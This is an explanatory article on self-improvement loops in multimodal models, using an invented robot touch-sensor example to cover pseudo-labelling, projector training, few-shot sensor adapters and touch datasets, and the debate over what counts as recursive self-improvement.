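# Self-improvement loops in multimodal models: learning a new sense from self-made training data

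## What a self-improvement loop is and what it needs

A multimodal model is an AI system that works with more than one kind of signal, or modality, usually text and photographs but sometimes sound, video, depth or touch. Such models normally learn from material that people have produced and labelled. In a self-improvement loop, the model writes or selects some of the training data itself, a training program adjusts the model on that data, and the adjusted model repeats the process. This approach matters most for new kinds of sensors, because the internet has billions of captioned photographs but hardly any captioned readings from a device like a pressure pad.

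Touch is a good example of the shortage. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a study of robot skills, that text corpora contain almost no quantitative knowledge of touch and that touch recordings are scarce too. Suppose a laboratory has a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, and a robot hand with a touch sensor in one fingertip. The sensor is a soft pad with a tiny camera behind it that films how the pad deforms. The laboratory has no touch labels. This invented example is enough to show one full round of the loop.

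### One round with a touch sensor

The first step is to connect the sensor to the model. The robot presses its fingertip on two thousand household objects while an ordinary camera photographs each one, so every press produces a touch recording and a picture of the same object. Examples like these, which capture the same object or event in two modalities, are called paired data. A network called an encoder turns the touch recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a much smaller network, the projector, maps the embedding into the space where the language model represents words. Almost everything in this step comes from outside the model: the sensor, the robot time, the recordings and usually the encoder, which another group may already have trained.

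At the labelling step, the model starts to produce its own training data. It is shown a photograph of a jumper, is asked how the jumper would feel, and answers "coarse wool, gives under light pressure." The laboratory attaches this answer to the touch recording and treats it as correct. A model-written label used this way in training is called a pseudo-label, and vision, the sense that supplied it, is called the teacher modality. People still write the question, and they also wrote the text from which the model learned its associations with wool. Pseudo-labels can be wrong when objects look alike but feel different. A wax pear and a ripe one may get the same label even though their touch recordings differ.

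Some of the labels will therefore be wrong, so the loop needs a filter to select which ones to keep. The simplest filter asks the model the same question several times and discards the objects for which its answers differ. This requires only computing power, but it misses every mistake that the model makes consistently. Better checks take more work. A person can handle a sample of the objects, a program can compare the word "rigid" with the measured force, or the robot can grip the object as the label suggests to test whether it drops it. Some companies and laboratories run model proposals, human checks and retraining as a continuous process called a data engine.

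Training then adjusts the projector, and perhaps the language model too, until the model can produce the surviving labels from the touch recordings alone. This step needs a lot of computing power. It also needs a recipe, which people write in most projects. The recipe sets how long to train, which parts of the network may change, and how much of the old image-and-text data to mix in so that the model keeps its earlier abilities.

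Finally, the laboratory tests the new model on objects not used in training, this time without the photographs. The test needs answers that did not come from the model, such as hardness measurements or the judgments of people who handled the objects. So the claim that the loop needs no touch labels is true only of training. A loop can run without any touch labels, but nobody could then tell whether the model had learned touch or had only learned to repeat its own guesses. If the new model does well, it labels the next batch of recordings, and a second round begins.

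### What training does to the model

The core of a multimodal language model is a large network that predicts text. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to assign a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. After each batch of text, training slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that came next more probable. The model writes by picking a token from its prediction, adding it to the text and predicting again.

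Images enter through an encoder and a projector, as touch did above. The projected embeddings go before the question as if they were words, and the model predicts the answer as before. This can require very little training. In the survey *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe MiniGPT-4, an early open-source model that joined a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model through a single projection layer and left both large networks frozen.

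After this general training, the model is fine-tuned on examples, each consisting of an input x and a target answer y. The training program minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of y, added up over the answer and averaged over the examples. A target token adds a penalty of about 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The formula doesn't take into account whether y is true, so a false pseudo-label affects the weights as strongly as a correct one, which is why the filter is so important.

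Reinforcement learning doesn't need written target answers. The model produces its own answers, a reward function r(x, y) scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For the touch model, the reward could be 1 when its verdict of hard or soft agrees with the force reading and 0 otherwise. The outside information then comes from the scoring rule instead of from labels. A related technique, direct preference optimization, trains on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. A model can make these pairs itself with fairly little effort. Deng and colleagues describe methods that deliberately distort an image and use the answer to the distorted version as the worse one in the pair. They warn that mild distortion sometimes produces the better answer.

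### One pass, many rounds, and a changing recipe

The term "self-improvement" covers a range of procedures, some much more ambitious than others. Deng and colleagues use it for procedures that change the model: m₁ = I(m₀, D), where m₀ is the starting model, D is a dataset that m₀ helped to make, and I is the training that turns m₀ into m₁. They exclude revising an answer within a conversation, which they call self-refinement, because it changes the answer from r₀ to r₁ but leaves the model the same.

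That formula allows several procedures. A laboratory may label the two thousand objects, train once and stop. It may repeat the operation with m₁ in place of m₀, then m₂, using the same recipe each time: the same question to the model, agreement filter and training settings. The system may also revise the recipe. After two rounds, for example, the touch system might detect from its errors that photographs are misleading for hollow objects, and add a rule that the robot must lift such objects before the system accepts a label. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, uses a similar case to distinguish the learning procedure from the "improver". The rule that chooses which failed grasps need correction belongs to the learning procedure, and whoever devises or changes that rule is the improver. In most projects the improver is a person.

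In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this difference into two formal definitions. They separate the part of a robot that performs tasks (its models and the surrounding code, prompts and memory) from the improvement procedure Φ, which adapts that code, trains those models and verifies the changes. A system meets the definition of plain self-improvement if it makes and keeps changes that depend on what happened when the robot acted, with no human writing into it, and after K rounds scores higher than at the start on tasks it could neither read nor train on. For recursive self-improvement, Φ must also be able to update itself, and each new version must beat the previous one in a controlled comparison. Given the same starting system, stored experience and budget, Φₖ must produce a system that is better across several tasks than the one Φₖ₋₁ would produce.

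A rising score over many rounds does not pass that test, because a fixed recipe could also raise the score if it had more data to work on. Zhou and colleagues found no system in the robot literature they surveyed that meets the second definition. Evidence is also scarce outside robotics. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They found 26 that claim a better improvement procedure, and only 4 of those 26 compare an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points at a matched budget.

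### Wide and strict meanings of "recursive"

People use "self-improvement" to mean different things. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the later history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reserved the term for improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Both conceptions are strict, and neither author had a working system that met his.

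Companies now apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to their products, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report, some leading laboratories include any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others mean AI that does the whole job on its own. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, uses the broader sense in the same report. He says a kind of recursive self-improvement is already under way, because people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Deng and colleagues also use the term broadly in their survey. They consider a model to be on the way to recursive self-improvement if it trains on its own data and then serves as the starting point for another pass, even if the training recipe stays the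 same.

On the strict side, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the autonomous form means AI that designs its next version, which designs the version after it, and so on. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives nearly the same definition: an AI system designs and creates a better AI system, which in turn creates an even better one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has this threshold in view when he puts the chance at 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could create its successor with no human involvement, a forecast reported in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*

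These definitions differ on two points that are easy to confuse, how much people still do and whether the method of improvement gets better. The touch loop could run for a year without human attention and still apply the recipe it started with, which would make it autonomous but not recursive in the sense of Zhou and colleagues. A team of researchers and AI agents could also improve its methods every month with people involved throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recursive improvement as something that people, AI agents and automated evaluators can share, and calls the stronger case "autonomous". For a training loop, the more useful test is the one in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

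*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 proposal from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, replaces the yes-or-no question with five levels. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the next level, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts after deployment, and at the highest, it persistently refines the methods of improvement themselves. Gains must last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems. The touch loop is at the lowest level, and it would move up if the model chose which objects the robot should press next. Bai and colleagues use a five-level scale that runs in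 the same direction. They place their own skill-writing system on the first three levels and do not claim that it reaches the fifth.

The proposal has not gone through peer review, and outside reactions were mixed. Peter Bentley of University College London told Live Science in *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense" unless they can also enhance their training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford thought the framework was useful for understanding the technical challenges and risks but not a practical road map, and doubted that there would ever be one clear moment of independence. Bentley's condition about real-world testing applies to new sensors because a model cannot determine through computation alone how an object feels.

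*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its weights, its evaluator or the research process) and by who validates the improvement. It mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the criteria or machinery of improvement also change. Chen and colleagues use "self-refinement" more broadly than Deng and colleagues do, to include training the weights. Nearly all of the papers describe bounded self-refinement, typically with an automatic signal inside the loop and a person who audits the outcome. The survey also finds that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the check is stronger, with formal proof checkers the strongest check and a model's assessment of itself the weakest. The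 papers are a sample classified by keyword rules and a single annotator, so the proportions are approximate. The pattern still makes sense, and it is a problem for touch, which has no proof checker.

### The survey's three parts and the missing modality

Deng and colleagues divide multimodal self-improvement into data collection, data organization and model optimization. Collection covers how a model produces candidate data, from unguided sampling, which is simple but wasteful, to carefully designed prompts. Organization covers verifying the data, then discarding it, correcting it, or saving hard examples for a later round. Optimization is the training described above. These stages correspond to labelling, filtering and training, the middle steps of the touch example. The scheme largely assumes that the starting model can already take in the modality in question. The survey lists abilities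 this model should already have, including a basic capacity to connect words to what an image contains, because without them the loop stalls or collapses. A model with a newly attached touch sensor has no such capacity for touch and has to borrow one from vision.

The survey also describes a difficulty that text-only systems do not have. A language model can write both the question and the answer of a training example, but most multimodal models take in images and output only text, so the images must come from existing datasets or a separate generator. Deng and colleagues include this distinction in their own scale, which is unrelated to the five levels of September 2026. It runs from L0, where people collect and curate all the data, to L5, where the model generates and curates both images and text. At L4, the model runs its own data loop but gets its images from elsewhere. The survey places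 only a few recent systems at L5.

For touch the gap is wider. The model can write about wool but cannot generate a real recording of a fingertip on it, so each round either reuses old recordings or waits for the robot to make new ones. Bai and colleagues mention a system, TacGen, that eases the shortage by synthesizing touch embeddings from colour images. But a synthetic embedding can hardly contain more information about the wax pear than the generator could predict from its photograph. Bai and colleagues prefer to avoid relying on touch where possible, for example by having the robot support a fragile object from below so that it does not have to estimate a safe grip.

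Most of the work in the survey concerns text, images and video, much of it at small scale, and gains may level off after a few rounds. The survey describes sound, 3D data and robot actions as emerging areas. Its closest example to the touch case is MLLM-For3D, a framework in which models trained on flat images outline objects in several views of a scene. Software then projects these outlines into 3D space to serve as pseudo-labels, so no hand-labelled 3D training data is needed. Geometry makes this transfer much easier because it determines which pixel belongs to which point in space. No comparable rule converts the look of a jumper into a pressure reading, so a touch model has to learn that correspondence from paired recordings.

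## Connecting a new sensor to a trained model

A language model takes a sequence of equal-length embeddings as input, so connecting a sensor means turning its recordings into such a sequence. The laboratory has to find or train an encoder, fit a projector to it, and decide which networks to update during training.

### Where the encoder comes from

The easiest option is to reuse an existing trained encoder. The touch sensor in the earlier example films its own pad, so an ordinary image encoder can process its recordings, although it may miss details that matter for touch. An accelerometer, which outputs three numbers many times a second, needs a different encoder.

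If no encoder exists for the sensor, the laboratory can train one on unlabelled recordings. The training program hides part of a recording, such as a fifth of a second of motion data, and the network predicts the hidden values from the rest. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. To predict well, the network has to represent regularities such as the rhythm of walking. LIMU-BERT, an encoder for motion sensors, was trained this way. The method needs no labels, but it needs many recordings, and the resulting embeddings are not yet connected to words.

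Contrastive training on paired data can supply part of that connection. The program takes a batch of pairs, such as touch recordings and photographs of the same objects, and measures the similarity sᵢⱼ between the embeddings of recording i and photograph j. For each recording it then minimizes −log(exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)), where the constant τ sets how sharply the formula separates near matches. The loss is small only when a recording is closer to its own photograph than to the others in the batch.

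ImageBind (2023) connected several modalities by pairing each with photographs. *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this removes the need for pairs between every two modalities. ImageBind still needed photographs matched with depth and heat images, however. If the touch embedding of a jumper is near the embedding of its photograph, and the photograph's is already near that of the word "wool", then touch and word end up close together although nobody paired them. Shared spaces of this kind are still used, for example with Point-BERT, an encoder for 3D shapes that learned from matched sets of shapes, images and text. The wax pear is a problem here too, because training pulls its touch embedding and a ripe pear's towards near-identical photographs.

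A laboratory can also connect a sensor without an encoder. Verma and Pilanci (2025), in *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*, removed the part of GPT-2, an early text model, that turns words into embeddings, and trained a new one for pieces of images and sound. They cut each image into equal squares, listed the colour values in each square, and multiplied each list by a matrix to get an embedding of the length GPT-2 takes as input. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image cut into 4-by-4-pixel squares would give 64 lists of 48 numbers.

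The text weights stay fixed, and a low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, A and B, to a weight matrix W. With a rank of 8, adapting a 768-by-768 matrix takes 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824.

On CIFAR-10, a test of sorting small photographs into ten classes, the smallest GPT-2 reached 76.6% with adapters. An earlier experiment with fully frozen text weights reached 72.1%, and an image network trained from scratch reached 80.1%. On FSD-50K, a collection of everyday sounds, the largest GPT-2 scored 44.1%, compared with 40.4% for a sound network trained from scratch. That network was hundreds of times smaller, so GPT-2's size may explain the difference as much as its training on text does. Both tests are also small classification tasks, which require the model to pick a category but not to describe or discuss what it receives.

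### The projector in numbers

The projector converts the encoder's output into a form that fits the language model. *Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) gives the dimensions for 3D objects. The input is a point cloud of 8,192 points on an object's surface, each with three coordinates and three colour values, so it forms an 8,192 × 6 table. The encoder, Point-BERT, groups the points into 512 patches and outputs a row of 384 numbers for each patch and one for the whole object, which makes a 513 × 384 table.

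Llama 3.1 8B, one of the language models used, represents every token by 4,096 numbers. The projector takes one row at a time and expands it from 384 numbers to 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096, with a simple nonlinear function between steps. The resulting 513 × 4,096 table goes into the prompt between two markers, together with a question such as "What is this?" The projector has about 11 million weights, compared with the language model's eight billion.

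### What may change during training

The usual method first trains the projector on captioned examples while the encoder and language model stay frozen, then trains the projector and language model together on questions and answers. Iskandar and colleagues tested whether the language model needs to change. For each of three language models, they spent 16 hours on one GPU training only the projector, and another 16 hours training the projector and low-rank adapters together.

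Training the projector alone generally gave higher classification scores than joint training. It also processed examples about twice as fast, though with the number of examples held equal, joint training was more efficient on one of the two benchmarks. The projector-only Llama version named 62% of the objects in the ModelNet40 test, against 55% and 58% for two versions of PointLLM, an existing 3D model, with another AI model judging the answers. Joint training also lowered some of the language models' scores on ordinary language, vision and spatial tests. Keeping their weights fixed prevents this, which is useful in a loop because each round of joint training could do a little more damage. However, Point-BERT's earlier training had already brought its embeddings close to language, an advantage that a new touch encoder might lack.

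Other evidence suggests that a projector learns surprisingly little. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, trained projectors on different fractions of a standard set of 558,000 captioned images. Training on 10% to 20% of the pairs gave most of the benefit, and scores levelled off by 30% to 40%. They also blended the weights of two projectors trained on different datasets, and the blends scored better on average than either original. This worked only when both projectors started from the same random weights. With different starting weights, an even blend cut a captioning score from about 80 to 0.7.

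Gröger and colleagues conclude that this stage mainly moves image embeddings into a region that the language model can use, and that many projectors do this equally well. Their method PORTAL computes such a projector directly, using only the mean μ of the embeddings on each side, their main directions of variation V, and the spread σ along each direction. With s for the image side and t for the text side, the projector's matrix is W = Vₜ diag(σₜ/σₛ) Vₛᵀ and its offset is b = μₜ − Wμₛ. The projector aligns the direction in which image embeddings vary most with the direction in which word embeddings vary most, does the same for the next 511 directions, and scales each to match the spread on the text side. The formula does not match individual images to words, so a picture of a dog need not land near the word "dog".

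After joint training, models that started from PORTAL beat the standard pipeline in three of seven combinations of encoder and language model. In the other four, they averaged 98% of its score. The models that started from PORTAL were weaker at reading text in images. Joint training still used a large set of image-based instructions, so the method reduces the need for paired data only in the projector stage.

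These results are consistent with those for 3D objects once we account for whether the language model stays frozen. If the language model is trained after the projector, it can learn what the embeddings mean, so a rough projector is enough. If it stays frozen, the projector has to learn the meanings itself, which requires paired data. A laboratory with few touch labels can limit projector training or protect the language model from damage by freezing it, but it probably can't do both.

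### What a model learns about the senses from text

The new sensor depends on what the language model already knows. For *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained their own language models so that they could control the text, running over 100 experiments that used 500,000 GPU-hours. In the standard set-up, a model with three billion parameters was trained on 30 billion tokens of text and then went through the same two-stage training with images as all the others. Sixteen models were each trained on a single kind of text, such as code, law, literature or writing about food. Other runs varied the share of particular kinds. Sixteen benchmarks measured four abilities: answering general questions about pictures, answering questions that need outside knowledge, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects and judging their positions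 in space.

Adding reasoning-heavy text (code, mathematics and science) kept improving the image scores until it made up about three quarters of the mix. Small amounts of text about how things look also helped, but adding more made little difference. The best mix in a systematic search had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text, though average accuracy varied little across that search, from 30.7% to 32.7%.

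Han and colleagues argue that a text-trained model has two separate visual priors, meaning abilities it brings to images before seeing any. The reasoning prior comes from reasoning-heavy text and helped with all three image encoders they tried. The perception prior has a more diffuse origin, though it was strongest after training on varied web pages. Perception also depended more than reasoning did on the encoder and on later training with images. The statistical evidence for the split is moderate. Across 105 models, scores for general questions and for reading text correlated at 0.37, scores for knowledge and vision-centric tasks correlated at 0.33, and the two pairs correlated little with each other.

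A larger trial complicates this account. Two models with seven billion parameters were each trained on a trillion tokens, and the one given more reasoning text scored higher on image tasks, 38.6% to 37.3%. But its lead was largest on general questions (2.7 points) and reading text (2.1 points), which count as perception, and only 0.3 points on vision-centric tasks. All the experiments used still images. If the split between reasoning and perception holds for touch, a language model could infer that fruit that gives under light pressure will bruise easily, but the ability to feel the fruit give would have to come from the encoder and the new training data.

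The wording of a prompt also affects how much of this knowledge a model uses. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) asked text-only models to imagine seeing or hearing what a caption described and to continue writing from there. They compared the models' embeddings with an image encoder's embeddings of the matching photographs. For each pair, they listed the caption's nearest neighbours among the other captions and the photograph's nearest neighbours among the other photographs, then measured how much the two lists overlapped.

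One caption that Wang and colleagues tested named a fried rice dish, nasi goreng Pattaya. Given a neutral prompt, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the captions it represented most similarly included one about a Sri Lankan lizard. When asked to imagine seeing the dish, the model described rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest captions were about other foods. Across all the captions, asking the model to imagine seeing the scene increased the overlap between its nearest neighbours and an image encoder's, and reduced the overlap with a sound encoder's. Asking it to imagine hearing the scene did the opposite. The effect depended on the model writing a continuation, and it shrank when the sensory words were removed. Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the overlap, so the details had to fit the scene.

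The practical gain was small, with accuracy on yes-or-no questions about captioned images rising from 64.8% to 67.1%. The models never received an image or sound, so the experiment provides no evidence about attaching a sensor. It may help in wording requests for pseudo-labels. A prompt to imagine holding the jumper might produce a better description than a question about jumpers, but Wang and colleagues tested only sight and hearing.

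### SEMI: an adapter from a few examples

Training a projector normally takes more paired data than is available for a new sensor. *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models* (İnce, Martins and colleagues, 2025) describes SEMI, a method that trains on common modalities and then adapts to rare ones. Its central part is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network.

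SEMI first trains one shared projector for images, sound and video on captioned material, keeping the encoders and the language model frozen. It then trains the hypernetwork. At each step, the training program picks one of the three modalities and gives the hypernetwork an instruction and some examples, each consisting of an embedding and its text. The hypernetwork uses these to generate a low-rank adapter for the first layer of the shared projector. The program inserts the adapter, runs different examples of the same modality through the projector and the language model, and computes the usual loss on the text. It updates only the hypernetwork's weights. After many repetitions, the hypernetwork generates adapters that also work on examples it wasn't given.

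Three modalities are very few to generalize from, so İnce and colleagues add artificial variety by multiplying the embeddings by a random orthogonal matrix. This rotates or reflects the whole set without changing the distance between any two points, and the result resembles the output of an unfamiliar encoder.

The hypernetwork generates an adapter for a new modality from a few labelled examples. SEMI merges this adapter into the shared projector and then trains the projector on the same examples in the ordinary way.

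İnce and colleagues tested this on four kinds of data absent from the earlier training, starting from 32 labelled examples. Satellite images and galaxy images show new subjects in a familiar format, a grid of pixels. Motion data from accelerometers and gyroscopes, and molecules represented as graphs of atoms and bonds, are entirely different kinds of input.

A projector trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to match SEMI with 32, or 64 times as much data, but it is a weak baseline. Fine-tuning the shared projector without the hypernetwork usually took 16 times as much data as SEMI. On molecules, it needed 512 examples to match SEMI with 32, and it overtook SEMI at around 10,000. On motion data, SEMI led at every size. İnce and colleagues again report a ratio of 16, with 2,048 examples against 128, but they list only 1,670 training recordings, which would make the ratio about 13.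 On satellite images, SEMI matched or beat the alternatives throughout. On galaxies with 32 examples, it led by as much as 200 points on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches reference captions.

Scores based on wording rise when a model picks up the style of the captions. The galaxy captions are very uniform because a language model wrote them from answers to a fixed list of questions, which may explain part of SEMI's lead. SEMI's descriptions varied in accuracy. After 128 motion examples, it correctly described one person as standing still but said another, who was walking, was probably rotating their body. After 2,048 molecule examples, it classified the neurotransmitter GABA as a type of lipid.

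Labelling 32 presses by hand would take the touch laboratory an afternoon. The laboratory would still need an encoder, because SEMI relies on existing ones (LIMU-BERT in the motion test), and training an encoder requires a large stock of unlabelled recordings.

### Practising on invented image types

When a new sensor produces images, a model may be able to interpret them without having seen any examples. Yuan and colleagues prepared vision-language models for unfamiliar image types by creating artificial ones. They converted ordinary photographs to greyscale, randomly changed the distribution of light and dark, sometimes inverted it, coloured the result with one of 22 colour scales, and then added blur or noise. For each artificial type, they also wrote, or had a model write, an explanation of what the colours supposedly measured.

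The models trained on about 50,000 examples, including 12,000 ordinary image tasks to preserve their existing abilities. Some questions were about what was in the scene or how the picture looked. Others required the explanation in the prompt, for example when a colour stood for an invented physical quantity. The models were tested on types of images that were not in this training data. The table gives the average gains for five models in percentage points. The last column shows how much the explanation improved scores on the "understanding" questions, averaged over the models before and after training.

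| Image type | Gain from training: perception | Gain from training: understanding | Gain from an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 6.6 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Depth | 7.0 | 3.8 | 32.8 |
| X-ray | 6.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Optical flow | 14.2 | 5.8 | not reported |

For depth images, explaining the colours to the model helped far more than training it. One model, Qwen-3-VL 8B, rose from 53.8% to 87.2% with the explanation alone, and training then brought it to 91.5%. An explanation helped little with X-rays, perhaps because the models had already been trained on some. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that thermal images and X-rays have inevitably entered the training data of modern models. The optical-flow images, which use colour to show movement, look unfamiliar but involve no new sensor, since software computed them from ordinary images.

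The method depends on pictures with three colour channels, and every input in these tests was in that form. The fingertip with a camera inside produces such pictures, so practice on invented image types might help it, but it would not help a skin of pressure sensors that outputs only numbers. The closest evidence for the skin is SEMI's test on motion data, the only test here using a sensor that records neither pictures nor sound. The molecules came from a database, and the point clouds that Iskandar and colleagues used for training came from digital models of objects, not from a scanner.

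## Labelling the new signal with senses the model already has

The vision-language model in the touch example could label a recording of a jumper from its photograph, without interpreting the touch signal. The same approach can work for any two sensors that record the same event, if a model can already interpret data from one of them. The two recordings only have to match in time and place, and arranging that costs a laboratory far less than hiring people to describe thousands of textures.

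### A touch dataset that a vision model labelled

Fu, Datta and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, in *A Touch, Vision, and Language Dataset for Multimodal Alignment*. GPT-4V is long out of date, but the published word counts still show the method's faults clearly.

Five people spent 20 hours pressing a handheld device against everyday surfaces and sliding it across them. The device held a webcam and a DIGIT sensor, which works like the fingertip in the earlier example. Software found the moments of contact by comparing each touch frame with frames from the start and end of the same run, when the sensor was touching nothing. This left 39,154 pairs of photographs and touch recordings for GPT-4V to label. People labelled another 4,587 pairs from a laboratory robot, choosing up to five adjectives for each.

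Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the whole photograph and a crop around the contact point, and asked for up to five adjectives describing how the surface might feel. The crop helped because the full photographs contained other objects. If GPT-4V gave no answer for a dark or blurred photograph, a program assigned it words chosen at random from other frames in the same run. The team also tried showing GPT-4V the touch recording, but this did not help because such images were too unlike its training data.

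Some of the labels were wrong because the sensor hid the contact point from the webcam. Others described properties the sensor could not detect. "Cool" appears 10,433 times in the dataset and "warm" 3,227 times, although a DIGIT sensor films the shape of its pad and does not measure temperature. "Reflective" appears 8,643 times. A few labels, such as "blurry" and "overexposed", describe the photograph instead of the object.

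Fu and colleagues trained a touch encoder contrastively on all three pairings of touch, photographs and text. Without the direct pairing of touch and text, the encoder's accuracy at matching touch recordings to descriptions fell from 36.3% to 20.3%. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model, to describe a surface from its photograph and touch recording together. GPT-4 rated each description from 1 to 10 by how well it matched what people had written. The best version of the new model averaged 5.03, compared with 4.49 for its teacher, GPT-4V.

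Fu and colleagues credit the human labels, which made up about a tenth of the data. Part of the gain may come from style, since people used 2.7 adjectives on average, GPT-4V used 4.25, and only the student had human labels to imitate. The student also copied some of GPT-4V's mistakes. For a surface that people described as "uneven, grainy, bumpy, hard", GPT-4V wrote "smooth, cool, hard, matte, solid" and the student wrote "smooth, matte, firm, cool, flat".

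It is also unclear how much the student used touch. With the largest touch encoder, it scored 4.85 from the photograph alone and only 2.80 from touch alone. With the smallest encoder, the two scores were close, at 4.66 and 4.56. Removing one input was a harsh test because the student had always received both in training. But there is also a more general reason to expect a student like this to rely on the photograph.

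### What a photograph can't teach

Let V be the photograph, S the touch recording and L the label. The teacher computes L from V alone, so once we know the photograph, the touch recording tells us nothing more about the label:

p(L | V, S) = p(L | V).

Now consider a student that receives only touch. The best it can do on these labels is to predict the average label over all the photographs that might accompany the recording:

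p(L | S) = Σ p(L | V) p(V | S), summed over the possible photographs V.

If two touch recordings tend to come with the same photographs, the student will give them the same label, however different the objects feel, as happens with the wax pear and the ripe one. The label L can't contain more information about the touch recording S than the photograph V does. Formally, I(S; L) ≤ I(S; V), where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

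A student that also receives the photograph, like the one Fu and colleagues trained, has even less need to use touch. Its best prediction is p(L | V), which it can reach by copying the teacher without using the sensor. The human labels worked against this because the annotators described how the surfaces felt.

An invented example shows which errors the student can overcome. Suppose the laboratory adds a thermometer to the fingertip and presses it on 1,000 closed mugs, 600 of steel and 400 of soft silicone. Of these, 300 contain hot tea, and a hot mug looks exactly like a cold one. Because of glare and awkward camera angles, the vision model misjudges the hardness of one mug in five, at random within each material.

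For steel, the student is therefore trained on 480 labels of "hard" and 120 of "soft". The touch recordings don't show which photographs had glare, so the student learns to give "hard" a probability of 80% for any recording of steel. For silicone, it learns to give "soft" the same probability. If it always picks the more probable word, it labels all 1,000 mugs correctly, compared with its teacher's 800.

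For temperature, however, the vision model labels every mug "cool". The student learns to do the same, so it mislabels 300 mugs even though its input includes the thermometer reading. With 10,000 mugs, it would mislabel 3,000. It wouldn't help if the vision model labelled a random 30% of the mugs "warm", because the student would then learn to give every mug, hot or cold, a 30% chance of being "warm".

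Errors average out only when they are unrelated to the new signal. If glare made the vision model call most steel mugs soft, the student would learn that steel is soft. Similarly, a silent video doesn't show the source of an off-screen sound, such as a smoke alarm in the next room. Sounds whose source is sometimes in shot, like a dog's bark, are less of a problem because the clips that show the dog can outweigh the ones that don't.

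The labels have this limit, but the encoder can learn more than they cover. An encoder trained to predict hidden parts of its own recordings might well separate hot mugs from cold ones, but nothing would link that difference to the words "hot" and "cold". A few dozen labels from people who had held the mugs could provide the link. So the laboratory should spend its small budget for human labels on properties the camera can't see.

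### Touch models since 2024

Later projects have combined datasets. In *UniTac*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 400,000 video clips from five public touch datasets, including the one GPT-4V had labelled. The model both describes and generates touch recordings. On PHYSICLEAR, a set of questions about the hardness, roughness and texture of objects in touch recordings, it averaged 66.5%, compared with 57.3% for Octopi, an earlier touch-language model, and 31.7% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. The improvement over Octopi came almost entirely from questions about comparing objects or matching them to descriptions. Octopi still scored higher on naming hardness and texture.

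Tu and colleagues also tested touch on a robot that had to choose which of two similar-looking fabrics was softer for a baby's skin and pick up a single layer of it. With only a camera, the robot succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts. With a real touch sensor, it succeeded in 19. A third version had no touch sensor during the test. It predicted touch embeddings from the camera image and the robot's position, and succeeded in 16.

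The success of the third version is surprising, because predicted touch can't add anything that the image lacks. The same puzzle arises in *TacGen*, where Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) also predict touch from images. They argue that touch is necessary for representing the physical world, because a sponge and a brick can look identical and still differ in mass and hardness. They tested how well simple predictors could recover physical properties from vision alone and from vision with touch. They scored the predictors by R², the share of the variation that a predictor explains, which is 0 for always guessing the average and negative for doing worse than that.

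In one of these tests, adding real touch embeddings raised R² by 0.585, and adding embeddings generated from the photograph raised it by 0.589. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that generated touch can relieve the shortage of real data. But if generated touch helps as much as real touch, the gain in that test must come from information that was already in the photograph and that the vision-only predictor failed to use. The generator had trained on real touch recordings, which may have taught it which visual details matter for how things feel. The camera-only robot may have failed because it also missed information in its images.

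The other results for real touch are mixed:

| Property | Vision only | Vision and touch | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (simulated objects) | −0.364 | 0.206 | R² |
| Density (simulated objects) | 33.3% | 40.0% | accuracy, three classes |
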